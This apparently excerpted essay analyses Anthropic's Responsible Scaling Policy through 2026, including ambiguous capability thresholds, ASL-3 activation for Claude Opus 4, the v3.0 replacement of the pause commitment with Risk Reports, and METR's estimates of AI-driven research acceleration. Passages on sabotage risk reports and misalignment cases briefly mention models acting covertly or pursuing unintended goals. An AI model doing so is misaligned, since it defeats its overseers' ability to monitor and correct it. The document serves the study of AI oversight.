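Anthropic supported a more realistic test, a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

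Because of this delay, a trial can show that models have reached a threshold, but it can hardly ever show that the latest model is still below it. Suppose a trial starts in January and ends in September, and the company builds two stronger models in the meantime. If the volunteers did much better with the January model, the newer ones are probably at least as dangerous, so the result is still useful. If the January model didn't help them, the company has learned little about the model it now wants to release.

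Some of the ambiguity, however, came from the drafting. The weapons threshold referred to "significantly" helping a novice, and Anthropic never attached a number to the word. The science of evaluation was immature, as Anthropic says, but better science wouldn't have settled how much help counted as significant. If a perfect trial had shown that a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, Anthropic's staff could still have disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A drafter can at least propose a figure, as Karnofsky did with his example of a more than 10 percent chance.

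### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. According to the model's *System card* (2025), the company had run a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, had experts probe it for dangerous advice, and tested it on a range of virology and laboratory problems. Anthropic still could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against.

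Anthropic had not shown that the model gave such help, either. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic thought the model was close enough that it should err on the side of caution, and it could return to the weaker ASL-2 safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need the stronger ones. The decision also rested on internal test results. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports Kaplan as saying that the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons.

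Precautionary activation worked as intended here, and the safeguards were ready in time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started putting them in place before any model needed them, because it expected that one soon would. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Kydland and Prescott's argument would predict this benefit from a believable commitment.

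This was a fairly easy test of the commitment, though. Anthropic later said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost to the company. It could be cautious and still release its new model, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would have done if caution had meant a six-month delay.

Anthropic also narrowed what the safeguards had to achieve. The ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft, had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote so that version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded any insider who had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop, but it came in the same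 month as the release, and Mowshowitz wants changes with that sort of timing to meet a much higher bar.

Anthropic had also loosened one of its 2023 promises. It had said it would define ASL-4, along with early-warning tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.2 described the next thresholds in words but left describing the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that precaution had another drawback. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. A company that can say only that it hasn't ruled out a danger can still protect its own model, but it has a weak case for asking competitors to do the same.

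### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

The same difficulty arose with the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. The lower part, AI R&D-4, still depended on whether a model could "fully automate" an entry-level researcher's job. A model that reached it would need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, which is a written argument identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

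At first, Anthropic had a simple way to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, which was to check whether it failed at software tasks of two to eight hours. But a model that passes this checkpoint may still be unable to do the job. A junior researcher also has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, work out what a vague request means, and keep a project moving for weeks. It is hard to turn all that into a test with a pass mark, and even harder to finish the test before the next model arrives.

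Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but still wrote a trial version of the kind of argument it would need for a later model that crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2025) published this as a pilot "sabotage risk report", with reviews by METR and by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were harder to judge. The automated tests had become saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be very useful, so Anthropic surveyed its own staff. In February 2026, it announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

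A staff survey is a reasonable way to answer the question. People who work with a model every day see failures that no benchmark records, and Anthropic's researchers know well what a junior colleague does. But they work for the company whose release depends on the answer, and an outsider can't repeat the survey. The threshold's wording also matters, because a model might do nine tenths of a junior researcher's work, and speed up research enormously, without "fully" automating it. Staff could correctly answer no while the risk that the threshold was meant to track was already growing.

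Anthropic handled this uncertainty differently from the uncertainty about weapons. It couldn't clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it acted as if the model had. With Opus 4.6, it found the research threshold increasingly difficult to rule out, but decided that the model had not crossed it. Both decisions may be consistent with the policy, because a threshold can be difficult to rule out and still be ruled out. But under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that has happened, and they have no written standard for doing so.

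In practice, Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without declaring that Opus 4.6 had reached it. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on its subjective assessments. It published one for Opus 4.6, and it had been using ASL-3 safeguards since the previous May. Taking these precautions without a declaration is a sensible way to deal with an unreliable test, and it avoids an argument about exactly when a model crosses the threshold. However, the promise was separate from the threshold, and Anthropic itself chose what would trigger a report.

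### What better drafting could have fixed

Even without better science, a careful drafter in 2023 could have specified whether reaching the pass mark triggered safeguards or only a review, set a numerical limit on how much help a model could give a novice, and said who could replace an outdated test. Anthropic's early difficulties with deadlines and placeholder tasks are therefore a poor argument for discretion. They are mainly evidence that it wrote its first rules in a hurry and for a situation nobody had faced before.

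The difficulties with biology and AI research are a much better argument for discretion. Nobody had a quick test for whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, so no drafter could have written one into a framework. Almost every new model would have reached a fixed pass mark on the tests that did exist, whether or not it was dangerous, and somebody would have had to weigh the remaining evidence.

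A company can decide in advance what it will do if it is unsure what a model can do. The default in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy did this, and it worked for Claude Opus 4. The difficulty of measuring capabilities is therefore a stronger argument for discretion in judging the evidence than for discretion in choosing the consequence. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in version 3, it cited the zone of ambiguity as one reason. It also cited two problems that better tests would not have solved: a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that it doubted any company could achieve alone.

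## What did Anthropic's 2026 policy put in place of its pause commitment?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. Version 2.2 called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic now promises to keep its existing safeguards, publish goals for better ones, and explain every few months how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

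### What Anthropic will do, and what it only recommends

The new policy centres on a table of four dangerous abilities. For each one, Anthropic lists the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic hopes to get the second set of measures adopted through example and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

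The two lists nearly match for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with something at least as strong. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, checks on who is exempt from the classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find a way around them.

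The lists diverge for more capable models. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the model's weights roughly to level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats.

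In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of a model that could automate AI research make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to finish several ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its important AI development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this, still fall far short of its recommendation, and continue training. GovAI also notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it didn't complete even its own plan.

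Anthropic still accepts a duty to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

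Neither duty applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic intended this, because it thinks a pause would do harm in that situation. But the duties also don't apply when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors have, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this is very hard to know. Version 3.0 therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure what its competitors are doing, whereas version 2.0 required stronger safeguards when it was unsure what a model could do.

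Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), safeguards against misuse, and policy. The goals are not binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company can't meet it.

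Some of the goals are quite easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. This is a real achievement, although Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Other goals were less demanding. One was only to launch the security research projects. Anthropic had done so by April, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

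Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, whereas a system card mostly describes one model and its tests. Anthropic must also discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its table and whether it is meeting the standards it recommends to the industry. If it thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must acknowledge this even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

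Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the format. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, consists of eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's own review of the argument. Readers can see exactly which step to doubt, but it is harder to show that Anthropic was wrong, because a claim that something is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is compatible with almost any outcome.

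### Which parts of the trigger loosened

| Part of the trigger | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two levels for AI research, the lower one being the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job | One level, a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Slightly less, but the early threshold is gone |
| Evidence | A report on each notably more capable model | A public report every three to six months, with required contents | Less over what to publish, about the same over which tests to run |
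| Decision rule | Apply the safeguards unless Anthropic can show that the model is below the threshold | Weigh the risks against the benefits, and sometimes against the risks from competitors' models | More |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role in the argument | Slightly less |
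| Consequence | The required safeguards, or a pause | The existing safeguards and a public explanation, with delay in two situations | Much more |

Since October 2024, two executives had been deciding whether a model met the condition in Anthropic's old policy, but the consequence of meeting it was still fairly fixed. Version 3.0 loosened that consequence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a "binary trigger", which is roughly right about the consequence but not about the condition.

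On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the research threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case when a model crossed it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so it was hardly a reaction to one model. Anthropic also didn't give up much in practice, since the Risk Reports cover similar ground. Still, an outsider who knew only the two dates would have reason to be suspicious.

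### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The announcement of version 3.0 gives three more reasons for the change: the thresholds were ambiguous, as described in the previous section; governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth; and no company could supply some of the higher safeguards alone. RAND's level 5, for example, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but thought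 this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky also argues that the pause commitment made it harder to assess the models honestly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, short of pausing development, possibly for years. Everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company enormous damage for little public benefit, so they felt great pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed it. He doesn't think this pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

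He also doubts that a lone pause would have alarmed anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help competitors raise money and hire. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if a company is tempted to understate a danger because admitting it would be expensive, that should count against letting the company govern itself. The commenter added that Anthropic had responded to this pressure by committing itself to even less. Karnofsky replied that people feel pressure not to admit mistakes all the time, and that this doesn't prove anything is wrong with how an organisation is run.

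Karnofsky's diagnosis is convincing, partly because it is an awkward thing for an Anthropic employee to admit. But the pressure exists only because the people who declare that a threshold has been crossed also suffer the consequences. Anthropic could have removed those consequences or let someone else make the declaration. Letting someone else make it would have kept the promise, but Anthropic would have needed outsiders it trusted with its secrets, and Karnofsky says the company was still working out which organisations could do even the more limited job of reviewing its reports.

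### How the escape clause widened

Both critics and defenders of the change cite the old policy's escape clause, which varied between versions. According to GovAI's history of the clause, version 1.0 said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

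Version 2.0 required much less before Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Competition with a less careful company would have been enough, even if that company wasn't malicious and no catastrophe was near. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

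Karnofsky writes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. That fairly describes version 2.0, which made the promise depend on how competitors behaved, but it is generous to version 1.0, which had an exception for emergencies. Somebody who joined Anthropic or recommended it in early 2024 had therefore read a different promise from somebody who did so a year later.

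Anthropic amended the policy before the situation described in the clause arose, and never used the clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the clause, and doesn't think that would have been obviously wrong. But staff would have been working to two incompatible plans in the meantime, and he thought abandoning a commitment at the last moment would set a worse example than revising it early and explaining why. Schelling's reasoning also supports revising early, since a company is less tempted to fool itself when no launch depends on the decision.

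### Was it ever a commitment?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had never committed Anthropic to anything. Its leaders could change the text, so whether the company paused would really depend on whether they thought pausing was a good idea at the time. He imagines running a website whose privacy policy rules out passing on users' private messages. A week after reassuring a worried user, he invokes a sub-clause that lets him amend the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. Nobody would say he had kept his word, even though his terms allowed the change.

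Karnofsky answered that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate. He had started pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants revisions to meet some resistance, though somewhat less than this one did. He also wants people to ask whether a change is good without presuming that any loosening is bad.

He is right that a promise that takes a year to undo has some force, even if it isn't binding. A company that wanted to release a model next month could not have got out of the old policy in time by the route he took. But the resistance came from inside Anthropic, because everyone who had to approve the new policy belonged to the company or its board. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, had to find a third person to hold him to his bet. Outsiders couldn't have known how much resistance there would be at Anthropic, or relied on it lasting.

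Some people relied on the pause commitment, according to Habryka. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. None of them told him that the policy applied only if other companies adopted something similar. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found clear and consistent. Another commenter said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions.

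Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what, and who had acted on it. He had mostly seen one quotation, from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who thought his critics were misreading it. Responding to a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger had said that the text was very clear about that, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. Habryka thought this missed the point, because people had wanted to know what Anthropic would actually do.

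Habryka gives one fairly specific example of harm. When people told him that America had to beat China to advanced AI, he would object that China could steal the weights. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to security that could withstand a state. He had always thought that goal unachievable, and Karnofsky now broadly agrees about the timescale. Habryka names no one, so his account is hard to check. But if he is right, the promise misled people long before Anthropic withdrew it, by making them think somebody had a solution.

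Karnofsky also pointed out that new projects often change beyond recognition, and said he would have expected this one to do the same. A commenter replied that changing a project is different from walking back a safety commitment. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "commitment", which Anthropic chose. If Anthropic had called the same thresholds its current plan, Karnofsky's defence would fully answer the objection, but the plan would probably have put less pressure on Anthropic's engineers and earned the company less trust.

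### Why GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first. The pause commitment had put more of Anthropic's reputation at risk, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

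They became more positive after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have honoured the promise and, in its own view, lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow.

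They also valued what Anthropic offered in place of the pause commitment. No other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way or included internal models in those explanations. Anthropic had also kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about the future.

They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". They say it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the most capable models. They add that other companies might loosen their policies too, without copying the disclosure. And if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, as Anthropic's argument implies, they think Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it.

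Williams and Freund say they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and their change of mind depends on that premise. If the chance was close to zero, Anthropic gave up very little and the Risk Reports are a clear gain. A reader who thought there was a fair chance of a pause, as Habryka's contacts inside Anthropic apparently did, would have to weigh the loss of that chance against the value of the reports, and could reasonably hold Williams and Freund's original view.

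### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months, and was still revising its thresholds as it did so.

The research threshold changed most. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from 2 April, specified the pace of progress, which is harder to double. A lab whose researchers become twice as productive may still be limited by the same number of chips, so its models might not improve twice as fast.

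In version 3.4, from 8 July, Anthropic decided that AI progress wouldn't meet the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old pace because researchers had run out of easy ideas, but AI tools doubled it again. The pace would be unchanged, even though half of it depended on AI. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may continue. A model could still cross the threshold another way, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

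This is a sensible reading of what the threshold is for, but it means that someone has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and that a company could automate much of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording matters because both of Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold.

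Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom the team would have to recruit if the best AI models were still those of 2023. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as competitors' models improve. Anthropic still has to judge whether a model is as good as a world-leading specialist, which no quick test could show.

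The remaining amendments concern procedure. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted something from a public report, but it now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

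Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. The current text adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This creates no duty, since any company is free to pause, but it makes clear that Anthropic might pause in situations other than the two delay situations.

### Can disclosure replace a promise to act?

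Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with disclosure, which would be a good exchange if a company that admits danger more often also causes less harm. Suppose a company that has promised to pause admits that a dangerous model is dangerous only 40 percent of the time, because it would then be expected to pause, and keeps its promise half of those times. The promise then stops 20 percent of dangerous models. Suppose that without the promise, the company admits the danger 90 percent of the time, because an admission has few consequences for it. Disclosure then stops more dangerous models than the promise did only if more than about 22 percent of admissions lead somebody to stop the model.

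That somebody could be a government, the company's board, its employees or its chief executive. Karnofsky's argument is weakest here. He opposed waiting to invoke the escape clause partly because he expected nobody to be concerned if Anthropic invoked it. But if people would not be concerned by a formal announcement that a company was setting aside its safety commitments, they seem even less likely to act on a paragraph in a long technical report. GovAI's researchers also expect a report that admits unacceptable risk to provoke less reaction than a broken pause commitment would have.

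He has better evidence that disclosure affects people inside the company. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff who wanted to change a classifier or grant an exemption often heard that they would have to explain the decision in the next update. He also thinks the old policy motivated people mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, and much less because anyone feared a pause. If so, the Roadmap should work almost as well, and perhaps better, since its goals are achievable. He suggests that a runner trying to beat her own record will go faster than one trying to break the world record.

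This is plausible for the day-to-day work of building safeguards, and the goal that Anthropic met early in October is consistent with it. But Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals partly because it expected to be able to meet them, so meeting them is little evidence of what it will do when safety requires something it can't deliver in time. Having to write an explanation will discourage a small change that nobody needs very much, but it is a weaker deterrent when the change is worth a billion dollars and the company can write a persuasive explanation.

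On 30 November 2026, Anthropic held models back without having promised to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. In a second essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

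Anthropic's decision to hold back a model is the best evidence so far for its side of the argument. Its leaders had kept the freedom to pause when they saw fit, and they used it at a cost to the company. The decision also weakens the assumption that Anthropic would never have paused under the old policy, since a company that holds back a model voluntarily might also have kept a promise to do so. That assumption had made giving up the promise seem like a small loss.

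However, the pause covers only general release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That is a kind of if-then commitment, but its threshold is a belief held by the company's own leaders. Outside the two situations involving competitors, version 3.4 sets no condition for when a pause should begin or end. If Anthropic starts releasing advanced models again in the spring, outsiders will be able to read its reasons but not check them against anything in the policy.

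## How did Anthropic conclude in 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold?

On 10 November 2026, almost three weeks before it announced that pause, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for AI research. Both of its remaining duties to delay depend on this threshold. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic base this decision on what it expects from future models.

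### The July 2026 wording

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

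The pace test contains one number, a factor of two, and several words that call for judgement. *Expect* lets Anthropic declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, before any measurement shows it, and honest forecasters can disagree about the same data. *Plausible* sets a low bar, since it could describe even a 30 percent chance that AI was responsible. *Substantial* has no figure attached, so if AI accounted for a third of the speed-up and hiring for the rest, readers would disagree about whether AI's part was substantial.

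Anthropic also has to use judgement to set the baseline. It compares the current pace of progress with its own estimate of what the pace would be without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help.

Most of this wording makes it easier to declare that the threshold has been met, which suits METR's description of the threshold as an early warning. But a company that would prefer not to declare this could use the same wording to justify not doing so.

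### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling its researchers' productivity. In the growth estimate from version 2.0, computing power contributed a factor of 4.2 a year and better methods a factor of 8.4. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two years of that growth, about 1,200-fold, into one. If computing power still grew only 4.2-fold, better methods would have to contribute roughly 290-fold. Since 8.4^2.67 is about 290, methods would have to improve nearly 2.7 times as fast as before.

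Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In this model, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times (2.7²) as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

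Under the same model, if every researcher became twice as productive, methods would improve only about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by about 25 percent. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be far below the threshold.

These figures depend heavily on how much labour contributes to research speed. If it counted for two thirds instead of half, doubling progress would take a little over four times the labour. If it counted for one third, it would take nineteen times.

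By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain by assuming that each line of code was as good as before. Under each of the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If Anthropic had defined its threshold by productivity, as some readers of version 3.0 thought it did, the company might well have met the threshold by the summer.

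### The August Risk Report

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

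By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its report that month, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

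The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Readers would reasonably have concluded from the public report that Anthropic was below the threshold, but from the private report that it was too close to tell. The public statement was defensible as a best guess. But version 2.2 treated a threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show otherwise, so a plausible crossing would have been enough to trigger the safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such default, so Anthropic could consider a crossing plausible in August and continue as before.

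### METR's two reports

METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July, the date the Risk Report covered, was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. From figures in the private report, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

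METR was not accusing Anthropic of hiding a crossing. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. They could think this and still find a crossing plausible, and no available measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

For its wider study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and hiring. Anthropic redacted much of this evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,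 but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the method of analysis, its central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

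When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told them that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

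Staff also answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and on average they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate that researchers would need to be about ten times faster for progress to double, but people are poor judges of their own speed, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

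### Had Anthropic crossed it by October?

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted material. She concluded from the published findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it as of July, because she was judging the evidence up to October.

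Her reading is natural, since METR found that progress had roughly doubled and thought AI was the main reason. The word "plausible" also means the 80 percent guess doesn't have to be right. Even if AI's true share were only half, most people would probably call that a substantial part.

People can still disagree about the baseline. Suppose progress was twice as fast as before and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of only about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic compares progress both with the past and with what would have happened without AI, so a strict reader could argue that it was still short of the threshold.

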